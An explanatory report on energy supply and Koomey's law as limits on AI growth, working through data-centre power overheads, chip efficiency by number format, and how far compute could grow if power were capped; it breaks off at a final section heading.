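# Energy Supply and Koomey's Law as Limits on AI Growth

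## Power, energy and computation: the quantities involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. The chips need electricity to compute, and cooling them takes additional electricity. The amounts are now large enough to matter to whole power grids. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts.

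AI companies want several times more computing each year, so electricity could limit AI's growth. That limit depends partly on how fast the world can build power plants and grid connections, and partly on how much computing each unit of energy yields. This yield has risen for decades, a trend called Koomey's law.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, so a machine that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules.

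Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, xAI used at least 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for the training, and the site had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts (MW, millions of watts). Peak capacity is a measure of power, and the local utility needs this number to size its lines and transformers. At that power, the site would use 3,600 megawatt-hours of energy in a day and about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in a year.

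The 150 MW is installed capacity, the most Colossus can draw, and no data centre draws its maximum all year. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average around 70% of their rated power. At that rate, Colossus would use about 0.9 TWh a year. Average use is a smaller share of the capacity that data centres request from the grid, because operators hold some in reserve for failures and maintenance. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at around 50%, but notes that nobody has documented the figure well. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) that someone who provisions a gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) probably uses about 600 MW of it. NVIDIA sells software to close that gap, so it has some interest in making the gap look large.

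Confusing average power draw with grid connection capacity can produce an error of a factor of two. Smith and colleagues' central projection for all US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh a year, which is an average draw of 74 GW. If the data centres use 50% of their connection capacity on average, they need 148 GW of grid connections. The same difference accounts for some of the disagreement between published totals. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) explains that some analysts start from installed capacity and assume how much of it operators use, while others estimate the equipment's consumption more directly.

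### FLOP, training and inference

The distinction between a rate and an amount also applies to computing. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in floating-point format. A chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, while the compute used for a task is an amount, measured in FLOP.

AI models use compute in two main ways. In training, a model learns patterns from data. Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Ostrovsky notes that if everyone on Earth did one operation a second, this would take about 400 million years. In inference, the finished model answers a request. Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a training run uses as much compute as a trillion replies. ChatGPT has roughly a billion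 weekly users and would reach that total after a thousand replies to each. Developers also run experiments and train models they later abandon, which use many times the compute of the final training run.

Training keeps its servers busy for months, whereas an inference service needs enough servers for its busiest hour, and many of them sit idle the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their full computing intensity, averaged over a year, and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030. They also assume that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. Under these assumptions, a training server averages at most 84% of its rated power and an inference server at most 36%. The activity levels come from conversations with industry experts rather than measurements, and some of those experts think idle servers draw considerably more power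 than assumed.

Developers keep adding compute because models improve in a regular way as training compute increases. Researchers call this pattern scaling laws, and it has held over many orders of magnitude. EPRI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. More capable models attract more users, whose requests also need compute.

### From watts to FLOP

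One identity connects the electricity to the computation:

**compute = power reaching the chips × peak operations per joule × utilisation × time**

A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by operations per joule gives operations per second. Multiplying that rate by a time in seconds gives the total number of operations.

*Power reaching the chips* is smaller than the power entering the site, mainly because of two kinds of overhead. The first is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, the site needs another 0.4 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment, mostly for cooling and losses in power conversion. The second is server overhead, the total power of a server divided by the power of the GPUs inside it. A smaller correction covers computing equipment outside the servers.

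*Peak operations per joule* is a chip's highest computing rate divided by its power. Analysts normally use the chip's thermal design power, which is the heat its cooling system must handle. NVIDIA describes this as a planning figure, not a prediction of how much power a given workload will draw.

The computing rate also depends on the number format. A chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but with less precision. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, lists NVIDIA's GB200 at 2,500 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 5,000 trillion in an 8-bit one, with a thermal design power of 1,200 watts. That is about 2.1 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits and 4.2 trillion at 8 bits. NVIDIA advertises a 16-bit rate twice as high because it assumes that many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.

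A newer chip may be more efficient in some number formats but not others, so a claim about efficiency gains means little unless it specifies the format. The GB300, the GB200's successor, draws more power (1,400 watts) but has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Its operations per joule in those formats are therefore about 14% lower. It improves only on 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

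*Utilisation* is the share of the peak rate that a real workload achieves. EPRI gives 30–40% for most large training runs and finds no clear trend over time. The rest is lost mostly while chips wait for data from memory or results from other chips. Smith and colleagues use the word differently, to mean how hard a server works over the year, including idle hours. A training server that is fully busy in their sense may still achieve only 35% of its peak arithmetic rate.

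*Time* is the length of the run. Many recent leading models trained for about 100 days. Longer runs need fewer chips and less power for the same compute, but EPRI reports an upper limit of 14 to 15 months. Beyond that, a rival who started later with better hardware and methods would finish at the same time with a better model.

### A gigawatt for 100 days

Suppose a site draws one gigawatt and its owner fills it with GB200 chips to train a single model. Epoch AI has estimated the overheads for this kind of system, which reduce the available power as follows.

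| Where the power goes | Divide by | Power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | – | 1,000 MW |
| All computing equipment | 1.4 (PUE at peak load) | 714 MW |
| Servers | 1.14 (switches and management machines) | 627 MW |
| GPUs | 1.53 (server overhead) | 410 MW |

At 1,200 watts each, 410 MW runs about 341,000 GPUs. Their combined 16-bit peak is 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and at 35% utilisation they achieve 3.0 × 10²⁰. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly six times EPRI's estimate for Grok 3. The site uses 2.4 TWh during the run, of which the GPUs use just under 1 TWh.

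Raising utilisation from 30% to 40% increases the estimate from 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 3.0 × 10²⁷. Training in 8-bit numbers would in theory double the estimate, but EPRI cautions that lower precision can hurt training or reduce utilisation, so the actual gain may be smaller.

The choice of chip matters as much. NVIDIA's latest, Rubin, is now on sale, and NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of them for a 100 MW site, with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At a gigawatt, a 100-day run at 35% of peak would reach 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly double the GB200 result with the same grid connection. In 8-bit arithmetic the advantage is about fourfold. These figures are optimistic because they rely on NVIDIA's power-management software, which the company projects will fit up to 40% more Rubin chips under a fixed power budget. NVIDIA evaluated the software on inference workloads, and it concedes that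 a site doing mostly training draws more power per rack and can fill fewer racks at first. Without the full 40%, Rubin's 16-bit total would be only about a third higher than the GB200's.

### Why less than half the power reaches the chips

In the table, the GPUs receive 41% of the site's power, which Epoch AI rounds to about 40%. The largest deduction, 29% of the total, is power that never reaches the computing equipment. Some of it runs the cooling system, because practically all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the operator has to remove. Liquid flowing through metal plates against the chips carries the heat to a water loop, and pumps, fans and often chillers move it outdoors. Transformers and power converters lose some more of the power, and lighting uses a little.

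Another 22% goes to the rest of the server, including the ordinary processors that coordinate the GPUs, the links that let GPUs exchange data, and storage. The last 9% goes to the network switches that connect the servers and to the machines that manage them. Much of this overhead is useful work, but none of it adds to the FLOP count.

Other published shares look quite different. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives the GPUs' share as 50% to 60% of the energy used at the largest operators' data centres. Most of the difference again seems to come from comparing peak power with energy used over time. Epoch AI measures the site at its peak, when cooling works hardest, and so uses a PUE of 1.4. Smith and colleagues estimate a yearly average PUE of about 1.145 for facilities that serve AI. Using that figure instead of 1.4, with the other two factors unchanged, raises the GPUs'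 share to 50%. NVIDIA's budget for a 100 MW site assigns 60 MW to "AI load", but that covers more than the GPUs, and it is close to the 63% that Epoch AI's factors give for whole servers.

The peak figure is the right one for calculating how many chips a grid connection can support, since the connection has to cope with the hottest afternoon. The average is better for estimating a year's electricity consumption. Epoch AI's estimate rests largely on reference designs and specifications for one NVIDIA system, but real sites vary, and some types of chiller are up to twice as efficient as others.

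### The two questions

The factors in the identity multiply, so their growth rates do too. EPRI uses this to explain why power demand has grown more slowly than compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, runs lengthen by 26% and chips become 40% more efficient, then power must grow by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold. This is close to the historical record. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train leading models is doubling annually while hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40%. The arithmetic does not show how a change in one rate would affect the others. A company that gets more efficient chips may well buy just as many and train a bigger model, in which case the efficiency gain increases compute and saves no power.

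Whether AI can go on growing like this depends on how fast its electricity supply can grow, given the land, equipment, fuel, permits and grid connections that new power requires. It also depends on how much further compute could rise on existing power if the supply stopped growing. With power fixed, most of the room for growth in the identity is in operations per joule, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, PUE cannot fall below 1, and for the industry as a whole a year has a fixed number of seconds.

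## The historical record: how fast computing efficiency has improved

Records of how much electricity computers use go back to the first electronic machines of the 1940s. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and colleagues from Microsoft, Intel and Carnegie Mellon University combined them into a single series. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, or about 55% growth a year. The term "Koomey's law" appeared in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). The name alludes to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

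### From ENIAC to the laptop

The researchers divided the number of computations a machine could complete in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Most of the speeds came from the economist William Nordhaus, who had placed more than 200 computers on a common scale. The researchers used measured power because the rating printed on a computer's power supply is usually two to three times what the machine draws. US Army surveys supplied most of the figures for the 1940s and 1950s. For later machines, the researchers used other people's tests and ran some of their own, for instance by opening 15 browser windows in quick succession to push a desktop to full load.

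The appendix to an earlier version, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009), lists 76 machines. The first is ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer that the US Army used to calculate artillery tables. It drew 150 kilowatts and did about 18 computations a second on Nordhaus's scale, or 437 per kilowatt-hour. A Dell laptop from 2009 drew 31 watts and did 13 billion computations a second, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵ per kilowatt-hour. Efficiency improved by a factor of 3.5 trillion in 63 years.

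To find the doubling time, Koomey and colleagues took the natural logarithm of each machine's computations per kilowatt-hour and fitted a straight line against the year. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on such a plot, and its slope *m* gives the doubling time:

**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ m = 0.693 ÷ 0.440 = 1.57 years**

The line accounts for 98% of the variation, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope corresponds to doubling times between 1.53 and 1.62 years. The close fit is unsurprising, because almost any series that climbs through 12 orders of magnitude will lie close to a rising line. Growth rates for shorter periods are much less certain. The fit for 1963 to 1981 rests on five machines. For 1958 to 1963, when transistors replaced tubes, the machines scatter so widely that the data barely rule out zero growth. The most and least efficient computers of 1959 to 1961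 differed by a factor of about 100.

The series also leaves out the kind of hardware AI now uses. A few of the newer machines had powerful graphics chips. The researchers counted the electricity those chips used but not their computations, because ordinary software of the time rarely used the chips.

### Dennard scaling and the slowdown after 2000

Computing efficiency was improving before anyone sold a transistor computer. Heat made vacuum tubes unreliable, so designers had a reason to reduce it. The smaller tubes and lower currents that made the machines faster also saved power. Koomey told MIT Technology Review that the trend was "a fundamental characteristic of information technology that uses electrons for switching".

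With transistors, the link between size and energy became unusually regular. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly proportional to *CV*², where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and *V* is the supply voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor:

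- Capacitance falls by *k* and the square of the voltage by *k*², so the energy per switch falls by *k*³.
- Each transistor can switch *k* times as fast, and *k*² times as many fit into the same area.
- The power per unit of area stays constant, because *k*² × *k* ÷ *k*³ = 1.

Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It meant each new generation of chips had more transistors and higher clock speeds without running hotter. A typical generation shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, which cut the energy per switch by a factor of 2.8. If a generation arrives every two years, efficiency should double about every 1.3 years.

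The voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold too. But a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off, and leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By the early 2000s leakage was wasting a large share of chips' power, and manufacturers had little room to reduce the voltage further. If the voltage stays fixed, a new generation of chips saves energy only through its lower capacitance. The energy per switch then falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8, and efficiency takes four years to double.

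In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey says the 2011 study did not examine the years after 2000 in detail. Koomey reanalysed the same data, found a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period, and attributed it to the end of Dennard scaling in about 2000. Many engineers date this a few years later, when clock speeds stopped rising. New data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on the slower trend. The 2.6-year doubling time falls between the two idealised cases above, as expected if voltages still fell a little and designers found savings elsewhere.

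A doubling every 2.6 years is growth of 31% a year. Over a decade, that multiplies efficiency by about 14, compared with about 80 at the old rate. The slowdown is visible in the original list of machines. A Gateway desktop from 2000 did 8.7 × 10¹³ computations per kilowatt-hour, and a Dell desktop from 2009 did 9.0 × 10¹⁴, roughly ten times as many. At the old rate, the gain over those nine years would have been 53-fold.

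### Peak output and typical use

All of these figures describe computers running at full load, which most computers rarely do. In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, proposed a second measure, typical-use efficiency, which is a machine's peak speed divided by the average power it draws in normal use, including the long periods when it is idle or nearly idle.

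Measured by efficiency in typical use, progress had hardly slowed. Between 2009 and 2016 the peak efficiency of servers doubled every 2.9 years, but their efficiency at a typical office load, 10% of full capacity, doubled every 1.7 years. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's laptops also doubled about every 1.7 years. The gains came from switching off idle parts of the machine. Koomey and Naffziger expected these gains to run out, because once idle power is close to zero, nearly all the remaining energy goes into short bursts of computing, whose efficiency improves only at the peak rate.

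Peak efficiency is the better guide for AI. Koomey and Naffziger note that servers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are busier than office servers, improve at close to the peak rate, and AI training servers are busier still. Better power management could still reduce the energy used for inference. On Smith and colleagues' assumptions, eliminating idle power would cut an inference server's average draw from 36% of its rated power to 20%, reducing the energy needed for the same work by a factor of 1.8, but the operator could make that saving only once.

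### AI chips since 2010

Efficiency figures for AI chips usually come from specification sheets, which is quicker than Koomey's method but involves no measurement. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Among the 43 with the necessary figures, efficiency rose 26% a year (interval 23% to 29%), doubling every three years.

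*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) looked only at leading chips and found that their efficiency doubled every two years. EPRI cites the same 40% annual rate for nine widely used AI chips, with an interval of 30% to 60%. EPRI considers the 26% figure statistically more robust because it covers far more chips, but thinks the 40% figure may better represent what AI companies buy. The 26% figure is also for 32-bit arithmetic, whereas Rahman's 40% is for 16-bit arithmetic on circuits that only multiply matrices, the main operation in AI. Designers of AI chips have had little reason to improve 32-bit arithmetic, so the 26% figure probably understates the progress that matters for AI.

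Recent chips give mixed evidence about the pace of improvement. NVIDIA's B200 does 127% more 16-bit operations a second than its predecessor, the H100, but draws 1,000 watts instead of 700. EPRI calculates that it is 62% more efficient, or 27% a year over the two years between the chips. In the GB200 system, the same design runs slightly faster at 1,200 watts but is only about 47% more efficient than the H100. Google's sixth-generation AI chip, however, was 67% more efficient than one Google had released little more than a year earlier.

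Speed per chip is a poor measure of efficiency because newer chips also draw more power. *Chart of the Day* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists the power draw of successive NVIDIA chips. Power per chip stayed between 225 and 300 watts from 2012 until the V100, and has since climbed to 700 watts for the H100 and 2,300 watts for Rubin, the newest. A good part of each generation's added speed therefore comes from using more electricity, and that part would not increase AI's total computing if its total power stopped growing.

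### Fewer bits per number

Chips have also become more efficient by doing less precise arithmetic. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so shorter numbers need much smaller circuits, and the chip has fewer bits to move around. Epoch AI compared the speeds of the same chips in different formats. On average, 16-bit matrix arithmetic ran 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 8-bit ran 13 times as fast and 4-bit 18 times. On the H100, the factors were about 15 for 16-bit and 30 for 8-bit. Some of the speedup comes from the specialised matrix circuits and better use of memory rather than from shorter numbers.

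Gains from shortening numbers are nearly used up. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more would leave a single bit. Accuracy suffers well before that, especially in training. EPRI's low estimate for hardware efficiency growth is 33% a year, midway between 26% and 40%. In its projections, the rate rises to 52% for five years if developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit training in that time and efficiency doubles as a result. It would then fall back to 33% unless developers could shorten the numbers again.

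Rubin shows how much a chip's progress can depend on the number format. The table gives peak operations per joule, in trillions, excluding speeds that rely on skipping zeros. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits. The H100's speeds come from Epoch AI, the GB200's 4-bit speed from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026), and Rubin's speeds from NVIDIA.

| Chip | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
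|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin, higher power rating | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Rubin, lower power rating | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

Rubin appears twice because its power rating is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that NVIDIA raised the rating from the 1,800 watts first announced to 2,300 watts. The same report gives a memory speed of 22.2 terabytes a second, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2, so the power rating may have changed again too.

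At 16 bits, Rubin is at best slightly more efficient than the GB200 and at worst 17% less efficient, but at 8 bits it is about twice as efficient. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes Rubin more than four times as fast, instead of the usual two, which suggests that NVIDIA devoted most of the chip's new circuitry to shorter number formats. In the nearly four years since the H100, 8-bit efficiency has grown by around 30% a year at the higher power rating and somewhat faster at the lower one, in line with the longer-term trends, while 16-bit efficiency has grown far more slowly.

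NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site makes Rubin look better than this because it is based on all 40,000 chips running at full peak speed. But 40,000 chips would draw 92 MW at 2,300 watts each, or 72 MW at 1,800 watts, before counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. A 100 MW site can hold that many chips only if most of them run well below their rated power, and then they will not all reach peak speed when the arithmetic is intense. The near-doubling of 16-bit training compute per gigawatt implied by NVIDIA's specification is therefore probably too high.

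### Whole supercomputers

Gains in chip efficiency would matter less if the equipment around the chips used more and more power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) checked this for 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. They divided the combined peak 16-bit performance of each system's chips by the peak power of the whole site, including cooling. Efficiency rose 34% a year, with a 90% interval of 25% to 43%. The most efficient machines on the Top500 list of general supercomputers improved by 31% a year from 2013 to 2023, the same as Koomey's rate after 2000.

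Almost all of the gain came from newer chips. Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year, and little room for improvement remains because PUE was already near its minimum of 1. However, where an owner had not published a site's power, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the number and type of chips, with a fixed allowance for the rest of the computing equipment. Those estimates would miss any change in the efficiency of servers or networks over the period.

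The largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had by then expanded to 200,000 chips and 300 MW. Its peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second equals 0.67 trillion operations per joule, a little under half the figure for a single H100. Despite efficiency gains, the power demand of the leading systems doubled every year, while their speed grew 2.5-fold a year.

### Makers' larger claims

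NVIDIA advertises much larger improvements than the peak figures show. It has said that the B200 is 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100 for certain inference work, while the peak figures show a 62% improvement. For Rubin, it projects up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200 when running Kimi K2 Thinking, an open language model. Rubin's peak 4-bit performance per joule is only about twice the GB200's. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a 30-fold advantage over the GB300 for AI agents that write software.

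Both these multiples and the peak figures can be correct, because inference often uses a small fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. The chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory to produce each token. If it serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them. If the users want very fast replies, the operator has to serve fewer at a time, and the arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI found that memory speed doubles only about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for arithmetic speed, so this problem has been getting worse. A system with faster memory and better links between its chips can therefore outperform its predecessor by far more than the increase in peak arithmetic speed.

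Some of the multiple comes from using shorter numbers and skipping calculations. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, describes a feature of NVIDIA's Rubin that keeps only the most relevant earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. NVIDIA says this makes some of the later steps about twice as fast. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* notes that Rubin's headline speed of 50 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second) relies on skipping zeros, and NVIDIA lists 35 petaflops without it.

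Measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the workload. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that the GB300 beats the H100's generation by up to 20 times on one language model and up to 10 times on another. The gains also depend on the baseline. NVIDIA cites a test by CoreWeave, a company that rents out NVIDIA's chips, in which Rubin delivered ten times the GB200's output per megawatt on the model DeepSeek-R1. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, put the gain on the same model at 5.4 times, using early samples of Rubin. They add that the gap is wider when Rubin is compared with the GB200's performance soon after its 2025 launch, so the older system has improved since then.

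For an operator who runs that kind of inference, the gain means 5.4 times as many answers from the same electricity. But much of it comes from raising a low utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%, so multiplying such gains from one generation to the next would be a mistake. For large training runs, EPRI recommends comparing peak figures, because developers already tune those runs heavily on whatever chip they have. NVIDIA's own training claim is much closer to the peak figures. NVIDIA projects that a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s could train a very large model in the same month. Since each Rubin may draw nearly twice the power, the training would use roughly half the energy.

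### How far ahead the trend is a guide

Nothing guarantees that operations per joule will keep doubling. Physics sets a minimum energy for a computation, far below what today's chips use, but it does not determine how quickly engineers approach that minimum. Koomey and colleagues cite an argument by the management scholar Ethan Mollick that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because engineers treated it as a schedule they had to keep. Competition among AI chipmakers may have a similar effect now. Such a schedule lasts only as long as companies can pay for the work and engineers can still find improvements.

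Engineers have so far always found new ways to make computing more efficient. The gains came first from smaller vacuum tubes, then from transistors, then from shrinking transistors while lowering their voltage, and more recently from matrix circuits and short number formats. Each yielded large gains at first and much smaller ones later. A trend line through the whole record averages over all of these sources, so it can't show what the next one will be. It is still a fairly good guide to the next few years, because the chips for that period are already in design. EPRI expects the gains to continue, though it presents 33% and 52% as plausible scenarios, not as limits.

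In 2009, Koomey and colleagues saw every reason to expect their trend to hold for at least another five to ten years. A doubling every 1.57 years would have multiplied peak efficiency by 22 from 2009 to 2016. At the rate Koomey later found, it rose about 6.5-fold. Although the trend line fitted 63 years of data almost perfectly, extending it overestimated peak efficiency by a factor of more than three within seven years.

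## The calculation: how much computing could grow with no added power

If the total power available to AI stopped growing, companies could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, so AI's total computing would keep rising, though much more slowly than it does now.

If overheads and utilisation stay as they are, compute then grows only as fast as operations per joule. When that efficiency rises by a fraction *g* each year,

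**compute after *t* years = compute today × (1 + *g*)ᵗ**

The table applies this to the growth rates in the historical record.

| Yearly growth in operations per joule | Growth in compute over five years | Years needed to grow 4.2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (broad set of machine-learning chips) | 3.2-fold | 6.2 |
| 31% (Koomey's law since 2000, doubling every 2.6 years) | 3.8-fold | 5.4 |
| 40% (leading AI chips) | 5.4-fold | 4.3 |
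| 55% (Koomey's law before 2000, doubling every 1.57 years) | 9.1-fold | 3.3 |

If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, its recent pace, it will be 1,300 times as large after five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about fivefold a year, or roughly 3,000-fold by 2030. Even if computers' energy efficiency improved as fast as it did before 2000, a cap on power would allow less than 1% of either figure.

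The gap is smaller for the industry as a whole. Single training runs have grown faster than AI's total computing because they have lengthened and used a rising share of the chips. Total computing doubles about every ten months, according to EPRI, which is 2.3-fold a year or 64-fold over five years. If chips' energy efficiency improves 40% a year, an industry with no added power would end up with about a twelfth of that computing.

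### How quickly the installed fleet improves

These growth rates describe the newest chip on sale, but the installed fleet also includes several years of older chips. Take a fleet whose power has doubled every year and whose owners retire chips at age five. If the oldest chips draw 1 unit of power, those bought in each later year draw 2, 4, 8 and 16, which makes 31 units in all. Set the efficiency of the newest chips to 1 and let each earlier year's chips be worse by a factor of 1.4. The fleet's compute is then

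**16 + 8/1.4 + 4/1.4² + 2/1.4³ + 1/1.4⁴ = 24.7**

Suppose power is now capped at 31 units. A year later, the owners retire the oldest chips and use the freed unit of power for new ones with an efficiency of 1.4. They lose 0.26 units of compute and gain 1.4, so the total rises about 5%, to 25.9. If they replaced every chip instead, the total would be 31 × 1.4 = 43.4, a rise of 75%. That rise combines a factor of 1.4 from the new generation's better efficiency with a factor of 1.25 from clearing out the older chips.

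| Years after the cap | Share of power switched to new chips that year | Compute if chips retire at five | Rise over the year | Compute if owners replace every chip each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.05 | 5% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.18 | 12% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 13% | 1.54 | 31% | 3.44 |
| 4 | 26% | 2.55 | 66% | 4.81 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.38 | 111% | 6.74 |

Growth starts slowly because the earlier boom left a young fleet. More than half the power feeds chips less than a year old, and hardly any chips are due for retirement. After five years the owners have replaced the whole fleet once and compute has grown 5.4-fold, as the formula predicts, but about two-thirds of the increase comes in the fifth year. The assumed doubling is somewhat faster than the real fleet's growth. EPRI estimates that total AI power has been growing about 64% a year. Using that rate makes the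 chips' ages more even and raises the first-year gain to 9%.

The owners could keep up with the newest chip by continuing to buy 16 units' worth of chips a year, as they did just before the cap. That would be enough to replace about half the fleet annually, and compute would rise 51% in the first year and 40% in every year after that. But they would have to scrap working chips that were only two years old.

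### Whether owners would scrap working chips

When power is plentiful, an owner keeps an old chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Old chips currently do so easily. Epoch AI puts the peak demand of an H100, including its share of supporting hardware and cooling, at 1.7 kilowatts, which costs 17 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that the rent for an H100 rose in 2026 from just under $2 an hour to between $2 and $3. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and still rents for more than ten times the cost of its electricity.

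Scarce power changes the comparison, because an old chip uses power that a better one could use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that operators short of power should compare revenue per kilowatt. At the rents Digital Citizen lists, a B200 earns about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour per kilowatt of rated chip power, against roughly $2.90 to $4.30 for an H100. Replacing H100s with B200s would therefore raise revenue from the same power by about 30% to 100%.

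That extra revenue has to pay for the new chip. Without a cap, the B200 would add its full rent to what the H100 earns, but under a cap it adds only the difference. So scarce power shortens the useful life of old chips and makes new ones a worse investment. If a shortage of computing also raises the rent of old chips, the difference shrinks further and owners have less reason to swap.

The three largest cloud companies write off their servers over six years, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* expects that to fall to about five. The investor Michael Burry thinks even this is too long. According to Fortune (2025), he estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro replied that new software still speeds up chips as old as the five-year-old A100. Under a power cap, the first-year gain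 in computing would probably fall well between 5% and 75%, and its exact size would depend more on chip prices and rents than on engineering.

### Gains that companies can make only once

Some of the other factors in the identity can improve too, but each has a ceiling.

| Source of gain | Now | Ceiling | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation in training | 30–40% | 100% | 2.5- to 3.3-fold |
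| PUE | 1.1–1.3 | 1.0 | 10–30% |
| Longer training runs | about 100 days | roughly 9 to 15 months | 2.7- to 4.6-fold, for a single run |

Perfect utilisation and a PUE of 1 would together multiply the compute from the same power by between 2.8 and 4.3. Chips that improve 40% a year provide the same gain in three or four years. Nobody will reach either limit. NVIDIA gives a PUE of 1.25 for the GB200's generation and 1.1 for Rubin. If real sites match these figures, the improvement makes 14% more power available for computing, and reaching a PUE of 1 would add only another 10%.

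Past gains in utilisation are harder to estimate. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the cost of training GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the cost of replicating it in 2024. After accounting for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, it attributes a little over a twofold saving to utilisation and similar improvements, but the inputs are so rough that the true saving could be close to zero. It also examines a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time greatly between 2024 and 2026, but utilisation and similar improvements contributed only a factor of 1.1.

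Longer training runs give a single model more compute but don't increase the fleet's total. A cluster that trains one model for 200 days does the same number of operations as one that trains two models for 100 days each. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient as those that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit arithmetic would double that gain, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would let one run do 24 times as much computation with the same power. After that, only better chips could keep contributing at close to the same rate.

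A developer can also give one run a larger share of the fleet. EPRI put US AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025, so Grok 3's 150 MW training run used 3% of it. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company might eventually hold a third of US AI capacity and devote 80% of that to one run, or 26% of the total. Going from 3% to 26% would allow a run nearly nine times as large with no new power, but it would leave less for everyone else. Under a power cap, the largest training runs could therefore grow faster than the fleet's total computing for several years.

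### Why training runs do not last for years

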